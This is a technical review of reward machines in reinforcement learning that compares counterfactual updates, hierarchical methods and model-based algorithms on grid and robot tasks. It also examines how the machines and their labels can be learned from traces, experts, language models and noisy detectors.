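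Reward shaping helped the baseline and CRM on the two grids. It made every method worse in the water world with ten tasks, and it didn't help the robot. The difference may arise because shaping in a table works like a change of starting values, while a neural network has to learn the correction from experience. Shaping also made HRM worse on the office grid, and Toro Icarte and colleagues said they were not certain why.

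### Why many tasks and rare rewards widen the gap

When an agent rotates through four office tasks, the baseline learns about each task in only a quarter of the episodes, while CRM learns about all four in every episode. In the water world, the smallest machines for the ten tasks have 77 states in total, so the agent can learn about many tasks from one collision. When Toro Icarte and colleagues trained agents on the single task of delivering coffee and mail, CRM still beat the baseline, but by less. They included single-task experiments because their 2018 paper had none, and some readers had concluded that the method worked only with many tasks.

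Rare rewards have a similar effect. In the Minecraft-like grid, getting a gem takes five events, and the baseline receives no reward until it completes all five. If an agent exploring at random had a one in ten chance of completing each stage in the time available, it would finish all five about once in 100,000 episodes. With CRM, the agent only has to trigger the last event to start learning. The gap between CRM and the baseline was much larger in this grid than in the office.

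### Separating the machine from the algorithm

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, by Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, reports the number of steps each algorithm needed. All the algorithms see the current machine state, but only QRM and QR-MaxRM have the machine's rules. QRM is the same as CRM here because both use tables. The main tests used three maps on which moves sometimes go in the wrong direction:

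- On map 0, an empty 10 × 10 grid, the agent fetches a letter from the far corner, returns to the start for coffee, and takes both to an office in another corner.
- On map 1, the 12 × 9 office, the agent visits A, B, C and D in order, collects coffee and mail in either order, and goes to the office.
- Map 4 is a 15 × 15 maze with two coffee machines. Delivering coffee from the better one earns 1000, and delivering it from the nearer one earns 1.

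The table gives the average number of training steps, over ten runs, before the agent did about as well as an optimal policy:

| Algorithm | Has the rules? | Map 0 | Map 1 | Map 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Max on augmented states | no | 49,759 | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| QR-Max | no | 14,483 | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| QR-MaxRM | yes | 4,150 | 3,125 | 5,630 |
| QRM | yes | 162,040 | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |
| UCBVI on augmented states (best of three versions) | no | 142,015 | 250,800 | 80,160 |

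QR-Max learns the environment once for all machine states, which made it 3.4 times faster than R-Max on map 0, 11 times faster on map 1 and 4 times faster on map 4. QR-MaxRM was faster than QR-Max by factors of 3.5, 8 and 3.6 on the same maps.

The choice of learning algorithm mattered as much as access to the reward machine. On map 0, QRM had the rules but needed more than three times as many steps as R-Max, which didn't have them, and 39 times as many as QR-MaxRM, which did. The difference was largest on map 4, where QRM took nearly ten million steps. QRM explores by making occasional random moves, so once it had found the nearer coffee machine, it rarely got as far as the better one. R-Max assumes that untested moves lead to high rewards, so it searched the rest of the maze.

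### How the saving grows with the machine

Trapasso and colleagues also ran five tasks on each of three office maps, with 30 runs per task, and included ordinary Q-learning. The four original office tasks need machines with two or four states, and the combined task from map 1 needs eight. The table shows how many times fewer steps the second algorithm in each pair needed:

| Machine states | Q-learning to QRM | R-Max to QR-Max | Predicted, R-Max to QR-Max | QR-Max to QR-MaxRM |
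|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5–1.9 | 1.6–2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8–3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6–3.6 | 3.2–5.1 | 3.9 | 4.9–5.1 |
| 8 | 5.5–6.1 | 7.5–9.9 | 7.6 | 9.3–10.8 |

The predictions, calculated from the sample totals in QR-Max's guarantee with the experiments' threshold of 39 visits, fit the results well. The saving from QRM's counterfactual updates also grows with the size of the machine but stays below |U|, as expected if each step gives at most |U| useful updates.

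The last column is harder to explain. QR-MaxRM was 3 to 11 times faster than QR-Max, although having the rules in advance should save only a few percent of the samples, because QR-Max learns each rule of a deterministic machine from a single visit. QR-MaxRM also needed fewer steps on longer tasks. On the 12 × 9 map, it took 10,964 steps to learn coffee delivery but only 4,107 to learn the task with eight machine states.

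The likely cause is how QR-MaxRM counts visits. It applies its usual updates to both real and counterfactual experiences. If each experience raises the visit count for the same cell and action, one real step counts as several. With eight machine states, an action would then reach the threshold of 39 after about five real trials. QR-Max might achieve a similar saving with a lower threshold, since Trapasso and colleagues found that its training time was roughly proportional to the threshold. In that case, QR-MaxRM's results show mainly that five trials were enough on these maps.

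A better test of the rules' value is R-MaxRM, which is R-Max with the rules and counterfactual updates. It keeps a separate count for each machine state, so one real step adds only one visit to each count. Averaged over the five tasks, the three algorithms needed:

| Map | R-Max | QR-Max | R-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 9 | 136,622 | 31,316 | 26,776 |
| 12 × 12 | 307,805 | 69,494 | 60,058 |
| 15 × 15 | 567,680 | 116,237 | 97,639 |

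R-MaxRM needed only about 15% fewer steps than QR-Max, which had to discover the rules. Most of the saving over R-Max therefore came from sharing experience between machine states. An agent can do this without the rules if it sees the current machine state. Trapasso and colleagues write that supplying the rules reduced steps by a factor of 10 to 50, but in their figures the factor is between about 2 and 12.

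The exact step counts also depend on the stopping rule. Training ended when a statistical test no longer found a difference between the agent's returns and those of an optimal policy. Repeating the test during training makes a run more likely to stop early by luck. The step count for QR-MaxRM on the hardest 12 × 12 task is 3,767 in one part of the paper and 8,396 in another. The ratios between algorithms are more reliable where they hold across all three maps.

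### Machines with timing

*Continuous-Time Reward Machines* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2025) extends reward machines to environments where moves take varying amounts of time. The average duration of a move can depend on the machine state. In one test, a vehicle collects medical supplies and takes them to a hospital, traveling at different speeds before and after the pickup.

A counterfactual experience then needs a duration as well as a reward. If a move takes two minutes on average without the supplies and one minute with them, each step can update the machine state without supplies using a duration of two minutes and the state with supplies using one minute. Falah and colleagues tested agents that knew these averages and agents that had to estimate them from observed moves. They compared both with tabular Q-learning that had no access to the machine's rules or timings.

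The experiments ran each method ten times on four tasks. Both counterfactual methods learned faster than the baseline on all four, but the paper shows the gains only as curves. Agents that estimated the durations did about as well as agents that knew them. This may be because the discounting was very mild. If the unit of time is a minute, a two-minute move reduces the value of later rewards by only about 0.2% under the paper's settings, so a small error in the duration hardly matters.

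The effect of reward shaping varied by task:

- With the hospital vehicle, shaping sped up the counterfactual methods, but the baseline did poorly even with it.
- In a traffic task where a fire engine and a car move in turn, every method did poorly without shaping.
- When the fire engine and the car moved at the same time, shaping made little difference.
- In a treasure hunt, the baseline needed shaping to do well, while the counterfactual methods did well either way.

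Falah and colleagues suggest that shaping helps less with small machines. But it helped with the vehicle's three-state machine and the first traffic task's four-state machine, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. In *About Time*, updates for other clock readings and delays raised returns in both the frozen lake task and the taxi task.

### Machines with several objectives

In *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026) gave agents two rewards that can conflict. On a 5 × 5 grid with buttons A and B, an agent earns the first reward by pressing A, B, B and the second by pressing B, A, A. Each reward has its own machine, and the agent tracks the states of both.

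There may be no single best policy, so the agent looks for the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which neither return can be increased without reducing the other. Pareto Q-learning stores a set of possible return pairs for each action instead of a single value. Aronis and colleagues trained it with and without CRM, for 50,000 steps each.

The gain depended on whether the agent could earn each reward repeatedly:

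- When either reward ended the episode, there were two optimal policies. CRM found both by the first evaluation, after 1,000 steps, while the baseline needed a few evaluations.
- When the agent could earn the first reward once and the second repeatedly, CRM found the whole front. The baseline found only a couple of points on it.
- When the agent could earn both rewards repeatedly, CRM again found the whole front and the baseline missed parts of it. But when the researchers ran the learned policies, the baseline's covered a wider range of trade-offs.

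Aronis and colleagues attribute the last result to the limit of 200 steps per episode. CRM's policies were meant for endless episodes, and many of them looked alike when episodes were cut short. CRM still scored higher on expected utility, which averages how useful the policies would be to people who weight the two rewards differently.

In the second case, the baseline may have failed because it explored too little. It found one good policy early, and that policy's estimated value kept rising during training. Policies that delayed the first reward always seemed worse because their estimates lagged behind. More training might have corrected this, so the result doesn't show that the baseline could never find the front.

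### Running times

CRM and HRM take more computing time in most settings. Toro Icarte and colleagues report these averages:

| Setting | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
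| Water world, one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| Running robot, laps | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |
| Running robot, reaching the last point | 7.1 h | 7.4 h | 5.7 h |

With tables, the extra time for CRM is roughly proportional to the number of machine states it updates. CRM took 4.8 times as long as the baseline with four states and 11 times as long with 12. The smallest machines for the ten Minecraft-like tasks have 42 states in total, and CRM took 38 times as long on those.

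With neural networks, the graphics processor handles many experiences in parallel, so CRM took only 10% longer on a single water-world task. With ten tasks, the batches became so large that training took 7.5 times as long. HRM was the fastest method on both robot tasks, an exception that Toro Icarte and colleagues don't discuss.

Whether CRM saves time overall depends on how long a step takes. In the tests by Trapasso and colleagues, counterfactual updates cut the number of steps to about a third for machines with four states. If each step also took 4.8 times as long, as it did in the office, the baseline would finish first. The two figures come from different software, so the comparison is rough. On a physical robot that takes a second per step, the extra computation would hardly matter.

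Aronis and colleagues also found that CRM took longer to train than the baseline in every test. Its training time ranged from 1.6 times the baseline's in the simplest case (0.8 minutes instead of 0.5) to 4.6 times in the case where the baseline missed most of the front.

### Would extra updates alone have been enough?

A learner can save steps without a reward machine by making more updates from each step. Dyna, an older algorithm, builds a model from its experience and uses it to make extra updates between real steps. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore report that Dyna needed about ten times fewer steps than Q-learning to find an optimal policy, but about six times the computation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ran a similar test in a small maze and estimates that with 50 extra updates per step, each real step contributed roughly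 ten times as much to improving the policy.

CRM also makes extra updates, so a fair test would give the baseline the same number. *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (2018) reports such a control in a related setting. It compares a Dyna method that had a perfect model of each video game with ordinary deep Q-learning that used only real experience but made 100 times its usual number of updates. The Dyna method did little better than this baseline in any game except Seaquest, so most of its apparent advantage had come from the extra updates.

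Comparing CRM with a baseline that reuses its real experience more often, in batches as large as CRM's, would show how much the counterfactual experiences add. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

The control would probably matter least where rewards are rare. Until the baseline makes its first coffee delivery, every reward in its memory is 0, so it can't learn that the office is valuable by replaying those experiences. CRM can learn this without a delivery. Extra updates are therefore unlikely to have helped the baseline much in the robot's lap task. They might close more of the gap on a single office task, where the baseline soon finds the reward. The Q-values there also started too high, and extra updates would have helped the baseline lower them and move on to untried actions.

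The comparison between R-Max and QR-Max largely avoids this problem. Both algorithms replan from their stored estimates whenever they have enough new data, so neither is short of updates. QR-Max's savings of 1.6 to 9.9 times on the 15 office tasks come from how it uses its samples. But R-Max is an easy baseline to beat, because its separate visit counts leave much of its data unused.

### Beyond small grids

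The grids in these studies have between 25 and 225 cells, and most of the machines have ten states or fewer. The absolute savings were greater on larger maps, but the ratios were similar. For the task with eight machine states, Q-learning needed 5.5 times as many steps as QRM on the 12 × 9 map and 6.1 times as many on the 15 × 15 map. This suggests that the ratio depends more on the machine than on the size of the map. Even a 15 × 15 grid is small enough for an agent to try every move many times, which is impossible in most practical problems.

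Trapasso and colleagues also tested continuous versions of the office and a frozen lake. Bucket-QR-Max, which groups similar states together, came close to the best possible performance in about 50 episodes, while deep Q-learning needed more than 500. The tenfold gain can't be credited to the reward machine alone, because Bucket-QR-Max also builds a model, while deep Q-learning trains a neural network.

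The best evidence from larger problems comes from simulated robots. Sun and Lespérance repeated the lap task ten times with CRM and HRM and got results consistent with the 2022 paper. They then replaced DDPG with SAC, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. SAC with CRM needed 150,000 steps to match the performance of DDPG with CRM, up to 20 times fewer. In its best episodes it completed about 11 laps, three more than DDPG with CRM. On the two tasks where they tested SAC and DDPG with and without CRM, both did clearly better with it.

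TD3 failed when Sun and Lespérance combined it with CRM, although it worked without CRM on the easier tasks. They suggest two reasons. TD3 uses the lower of two value estimates, which may discourage the agent from actions that advance the machine, and it adds noise to the actions it evaluates. The first reason is doubtful because their version of SAC also uses the lower of two estimates and learned well. Whatever the cause, adding valid experiences to a neural network's training data doesn't guarantee better learning.

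HRM did reasonably well with the running robot, which can only move forward or backward, but earned little reward with a four-legged robot that could move in any direction. Sun and Lespérance think more complex movement widens the gap between policies that are good for one stage and those that are good for the whole task. Both versions of CRM still learned useful policies for the four-legged robot.

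*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* tests reward machines on robots that work from camera images. On some of its tasks, ordinary deep Q-learning didn't learn to tell good actions from bad ones, and the policies it learned often failed on long tasks. Reward machines helped the network learn more accurate values for each stage. However, the machines also gave frequent rewards during the task, which can make it easier even for a learner that isn't given the rules.

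## Do the savings survive when the machine or its labels must be learned?

Some of the savings survive. An agent that must learn the machine can share experience between machine states once it has the right machine, but it gets no help finding its first reward, which is where a known machine helped most. Accurate labels matter as much as accurate rules, and in one test, random errors in 2% of the labels cut an agent's success rate by almost half.

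In the comparisons so far, the agent was given correct rules and labels. If the agent has to learn the machine, a fair count of its training steps includes those it spent learning the machine, but not all studies include them.

### Inferring a machine from traces

A trace is the sequence of labels and rewards from one episode. Many methods look for the smallest machine that reproduces the traces, and revise it when it fails to reproduce a new one. Krug and Neider use a typical version of this method. The learner starts with a one-state machine and trains on it, updating the Q-values for every machine state after each step, as CRM does. If the rewards in an episode differ from those the machine predicted, the learner stores the episode as a counterexample. A constraint solver then searches for a machine that fits all the counterexamples, trying one state, then two, and so on. The learner resets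 its Q-values and continues with the new machine.

Suppose the task is coffee delivery without decorations, and the learner ignores empty labels and assumes that unseen steps earn nothing. It might collect these counterexamples:

| Counterexample | Rewards | Smallest machine that fits |
|---|---|---|
| coffee, office | 0, 1 | one state, in which office earns 1 |
| office | 0 | two states: coffee leads from u₀ to u₁, and office earns 1 only in u₁ |
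| office, office | 0, 0 | as above, and office in u₀ leads back to u₀ |
| coffee, coffee, office | 0, 0, 1 | as above, and coffee in u₁ leads back to u₁ |

The one-state machine wrongly predicts a reward at the office, and the agent soon discovers the error because it goes straight there to collect it. After two counterexamples, four two-state machines still fit, because the learner has not yet observed where office leads from u₀ or where coffee leads from u₁. It needs the last two counterexamples only if the solver chose those transitions wrongly.

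According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, several methods shorten traces by removing empty labels and merging repeated ones. This would make the last two rows unnecessary, but the learner could no longer represent a task that requires two consecutive coffees.

Before the first delivery, every reward is 0, so a one-state machine that never gives a reward fits all the traces. CRM has no reward to spread through that machine, so the agent takes as long as the baseline to get its first reward. In the combination lock, this takes hundreds of billions of failed episodes on average.

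### Histories the learner has not seen

A learned machine can fit every trace so far and still predict the wrong rewards for other histories. If it predicts a reward that doesn't exist, the agent will probably discover the mistake by trying to collect it. A reward missing from the machine can go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose delivering mail earns 5 and delivering coffee earns 1, but the agent has only ever delivered coffee. Its machine predicts no reward for mail, so the agent would try delivering mail only through random exploration.

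Krug and Neider prove that their method eventually finds an equivalent machine if every possible sequence of environment states keeps occurring and the available formulas can express the task. The number of such sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the proof gives no rate of convergence.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* limits how long a history a learner needs when it infers the machine from an expert's behavior. If the environment has |S| states and neither the true machine nor a wrong guess has more than |U| states, any conflict between the wrong guess and the evidence must appear in a history of at most |S| × |U|² steps. When both machines run alongside the environment, there are at most |S| × |U|² combinations of their states and the environment's, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the steps between the repeats leaves the environment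 and both machines in the same final states, so a shorter history reveals the same conflict. For the office with four machine states, the limit is 108 × 16 = 1,728 steps, and there are far too many histories of that length to check them all.

The environment can also make an event look unnecessary. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an office that the agent can reach only by passing through the coffee cell. The smallest machine then rewards the office label and leaves out coffee. It gives the right reward for every possible history, but HRM and reward shaping can no longer use coffee as an intermediate goal.

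The smallest machine can be even less useful when the agent can't see the whole environment state. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues) uses an example with three rooms off a hallway. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in the red or the blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Eating the cookie always earns 1, so a one-state machine reproduces the rewards. But the agent needs to remember whether it has pressed the button and where it has already looked.

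Their method therefore chooses a machine that predicts which labels can come next. It counts the different labels that have followed each pair of machine state and label in the traces. It then adds up the logarithms of these counts over all steps and looks for a machine with a low total. The ideal machine for this task has four states: no cookie, cookie in an unknown room, cookie in the red room, and cookie in the blue room. The agent collects its first traces by acting at random during a warm-up period, which a fair count of samples should include.

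If the learned machine also stores hidden facts about the environment, updating every machine state is not always valid. For example, the agent can find the cookie in the red room when the machine state is "location unknown", but not when it is "cookie in the blue room". Updating the second state would teach the agent about a transition that can't happen. Learning such a machine can therefore remove part of CRM's advantage.

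### Proved bounds for hidden memory

The main proofs about the number of samples needed concern regular decision processes, where both rewards and transition probabilities can depend on the history, as long as a finite-state machine can track the relevant parts of it. The learner sees neither the machine nor its current state. A task with a hidden reward machine is a special case in which only the rewards depend on the machine's state.

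Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, proved that a learner can find a near-optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps, counting both actions and computation. Besides the required accuracy, the number of actions, the discount factor and the largest reward, their bound depends on four properties of the process:

- the number n of states in the smallest machine that determines its transitions and rewards;
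- its reachability, the lowest probability that random actions lead to a given machine state within n steps;
- its distinguishability, which measures how much the probability of some continuation differs between the two machine states that are hardest to tell apart;
- its degree of determinism, the smallest non-zero probability of any next observation.

The bound grows as any of the last three shrinks. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid with two rows, and an enemy waits in one of the two cells in each column. Whenever the agent runs into an enemy, the enemies' probabilities of being in the upper cell switch. The distinguishability is 0.1 if they switch between 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.01 if they switch between 0.51 and 0.49, and the agent then needs much more data to tell which set of probabilities applies.

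If noisy parity functions are hard to learn, a standard assumption in cryptography, no algorithm can have a polynomial guarantee that leaves out any of these quantities. The combination lock shows why two of them matter. Random presses reach the state for 19 correct presses with probability 4⁻¹⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹². The probability of any continuation after a correct first press differs from its probability after a wrong one by at most the same amount.

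The bound doesn't show whether the saving of up to a factor of |U| survives, because n combines the environment and the reward machine. For coffee and mail, n would be about 425, the number of reachable pairs of cell and machine state. The bounds for UCRL-RM and QR-Max separate the environment from the machine, but those algorithms observe the current machine state.

Distinguishability can be low even in easy tasks. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) uses a maze in which a sign at the start shows whether the goal will be up or down at the far end of a corridor whose cells all look the same. Earlier methods told memory states apart by comparing the probabilities of individual traces, but with four equally likely actions, a particular sequence of ten moves occurs only once in about a million attempts.

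Deb and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of patterns, such as all traces that contain a certain event. Many wandering paths lead to the end of the corridor, and their combined probability can be much larger than that of any single path. In tasks with simple patterns, this exponentially reduces the number of samples needed for learning. Comparing patterns wouldn't help with the lock, where only one sequence of presses earns the reward.

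### Machines from observations, experts and language

Krug and Neider's symbolic machines use formulas instead of labels, and their learner can learn both the formulas and the machine. The user supplies a template, such as a box with unknown limits for each coordinate, and the solver fills in the limits. In one task on a 15 × 11 office grid, an agent earned 1 for reaching the first room, 2 for the second and 10 for returning to the start. The learner reached optimal performance on the grid.

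In continuous versions of the office and a mountain-car task, the method did well but not optimally. Agents given the true machine also fell short of optimal, so at least part of the gap comes from training neural networks. In the continuous office, the limits the solver found for one room were within about 0.002 of the true limits.

The search for the machine takes place during training, so the learning curves in these experiments include its samples, but they don't show how many extra steps the search required. The office task was also easier to infer because the agent received a reward at every stage. With only a final reward, the agent would have had to complete the whole task before seeing its first counterexample.

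*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* learns the machine from an expert's behavior, without rewards or labels. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. For a patrol on a 4 × 4 grid, listing all such pairs of histories up to length nine produced 414 million pairs and took about 25 gigabytes. The active method instead queries the pairs that split the remaining candidate machines most evenly. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, this can rule out about half of the candidates. The active method needed 292,000 pairs and half the computing time, and in its better setting it found the right machine in 96.6% of trials by length 13.

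These savings are in memory and computation. The method assumes known transition probabilities and access to an optimal expert's policy after any chosen history, so someone must already have solved the task. The savings don't account for the environment steps needed to estimate that policy or train the expert.

*RM-VLM* obtains the machine from a written description of the task, which requires no environment steps. A language model writes a list of events and then a machine that uses them. In 114 of 120 attempts, the machine was equivalent to one written by an expert. The other six were malformed, which should be easier to detect than a wrong rule in a valid machine. However, the researchers trained their agents with the expert-written machines, so the agents' success rates don't reflect these errors.

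A vision-language model labels images from a fixed dataset. The main experiments train agents on that dataset and don't count the effort of collecting it. The method also needs some correctly labelled episodes to estimate how often the model's labels are wrong. In a separate test on an 8 × 8 grid, agents learned by acting in the environment, with labels from a classifier trained on the model's labels. They did as well as agents whose classifier was trained on true labels. Both classifiers used the same dataset, so this comparison doesn't measure the effort of collecting it either.

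### The effect of one wrong label

If a detector reports coffee while the agent is in an empty corridor, the tracked machine moves from u₀ to u₁. No label leads back to u₀, so the machine's state stays wrong until the episode ends, and the agent heads for the office without coffee. If the detector misses coffee that is there, the error is easier to correct, because the machine stays in u₀ and the agent can return to the coffee cell.

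If the environment supplies the true reward, the cross-product baseline then records that entering the office in u₁ earned 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, one such visit cuts a correct value of 1 to 0.5. CRM avoids this error because it calculates the reward from the machine's rules.

When a label is false, CRM applies it to every machine state at that step. If the detector reports the office while the agent is in a corridor, the baseline records a false reward only if the tracked machine is in a state where the office label earns a reward. With CRM, three of the 12 updates for the four office tasks record a false reward, whatever state the tracked machine is in.

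Occasional random detection errors partly average out, because later visits to the corridor produce correct updates. But if a detector always mistakes the same cell for the office, the harm lasts, because the agent learns to go to that cell.

### Learning with unreliable detectors

Even an accurate detector produces many false reports when events are rare. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, a coffee detector is right 99% of the time, and two of the 108 cells have coffee. If the agent spent 100 steps in each cell, the detector would report coffee correctly 198 times and falsely 106 times, so only 65% of its coffee reports would be right. In 20 steps away from coffee, the chance of at least one false report is 18%.

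The paper's method, Prob-IRM, tracks a probability for each machine state instead of accepting every report as true. After one report of coffee, it gives u₁ a probability of 65%. This probability can rise too far if the agent stays in the same cell. Two more reports there raise it to 88% and then 96%, because the calculation treats each report as a separate chance that the agent has found coffee.

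To learn the machine, Prob-IRM samples ten plausible label sequences from each noisy trace. It then searches for a machine that balances simplicity against the number of sequences left unexplained, and it gives more weight to frequent sequences. If the machine predicts episode outcomes too poorly, Prob-IRM searches for a new one and restarts its policy. The labels are noisy, but Prob-IRM always receives correct information about whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

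The main experiments made only the detectors for the first event or events noisy. In the noisiest setting, a detector was right 80% of the time when it reported an event. With coffee in only two of the 108 cells, such a detector would still be right on about 99.5% of all steps. Prob-IRM eventually did about as well as agents with a handwritten machine on both the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task. It took longer because it had to find the machine during training, so the comparison includes the samples used to find it. In one water-world task, it learned as fast as agents with the handwritten machine. An earlier method that ignored noise did well on the office tasks with perfect labels but much worse with noisy ones.

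In the noisiest setting, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did less well with four and mostly failed with five. If each of five events has a probability of 0.8, a sampled sequence includes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and it may also contain false events. The learner then has few correct examples to infer the machine from.

When all the relevant detectors were noisy, the agent did better on the coffee task with the learned reward machine than with the handwritten one. False reports of coffee and the office gradually raised the estimated probability that the task was complete, and the agent stopped once that probability reached 50%. The estimate rose more slowly with the learned machine. Correct rules are therefore not always the best ones to use with unreliable labels.

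*RM-VLM* shows how much the method of tracking matters. Its robot tasks involve opening drawers and windows, and its labels come from the vision-language model. The table gives success rates for agents that trusted every label, agents that tracked probabilities, agents whose probabilities also took account of known constraints, and agents with true labels:

| Task | Trust labels | Probabilities | Probabilities and constraints | True labels |
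|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The improvement came from adding constraints, such as a rule that a locked drawer can't open; probabilities alone didn't help. Closing and locking remained difficult because the model often failed to recognize a closed drawer or window. In a grid task with strict ordering rules, randomly changing 2% of the labels reduced the success rate from 99% to 55% for agents that treated the labels as correct. Agents that used probabilities and constraints still succeeded 79% of the time.

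### Noisy rewards

Rewards can vary even when every label is correct. In the mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the price of platinum changes, so the same sequence of labels might earn 0.95 in one episode and 1 in another. No ordinary reward machine can reproduce both rewards. If the two episodes differ in an irrelevant way, such as the number of empty steps, the solver can fit the difference by adding states. The machine then keeps growing as it fits more noise.

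The paper's method accepts a reward within a known distance of the machine's predicted average. The average is enough for choosing a policy, because machines with the same average rewards have the same optimal policies. But noise in the rewards must not hide a real difference between outcomes. If one outcome earns anything from 0 to 1 and another earns between 0.1 and 0.2, every reward from either is within 0.5 of 0.5, so the learner could mistake the two outcomes for one.

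The learner searches for the reward machine during training, so the samples used in that search count toward the total. It converges to an optimal policy in the limit, but it must be given an upper bound on the noise.
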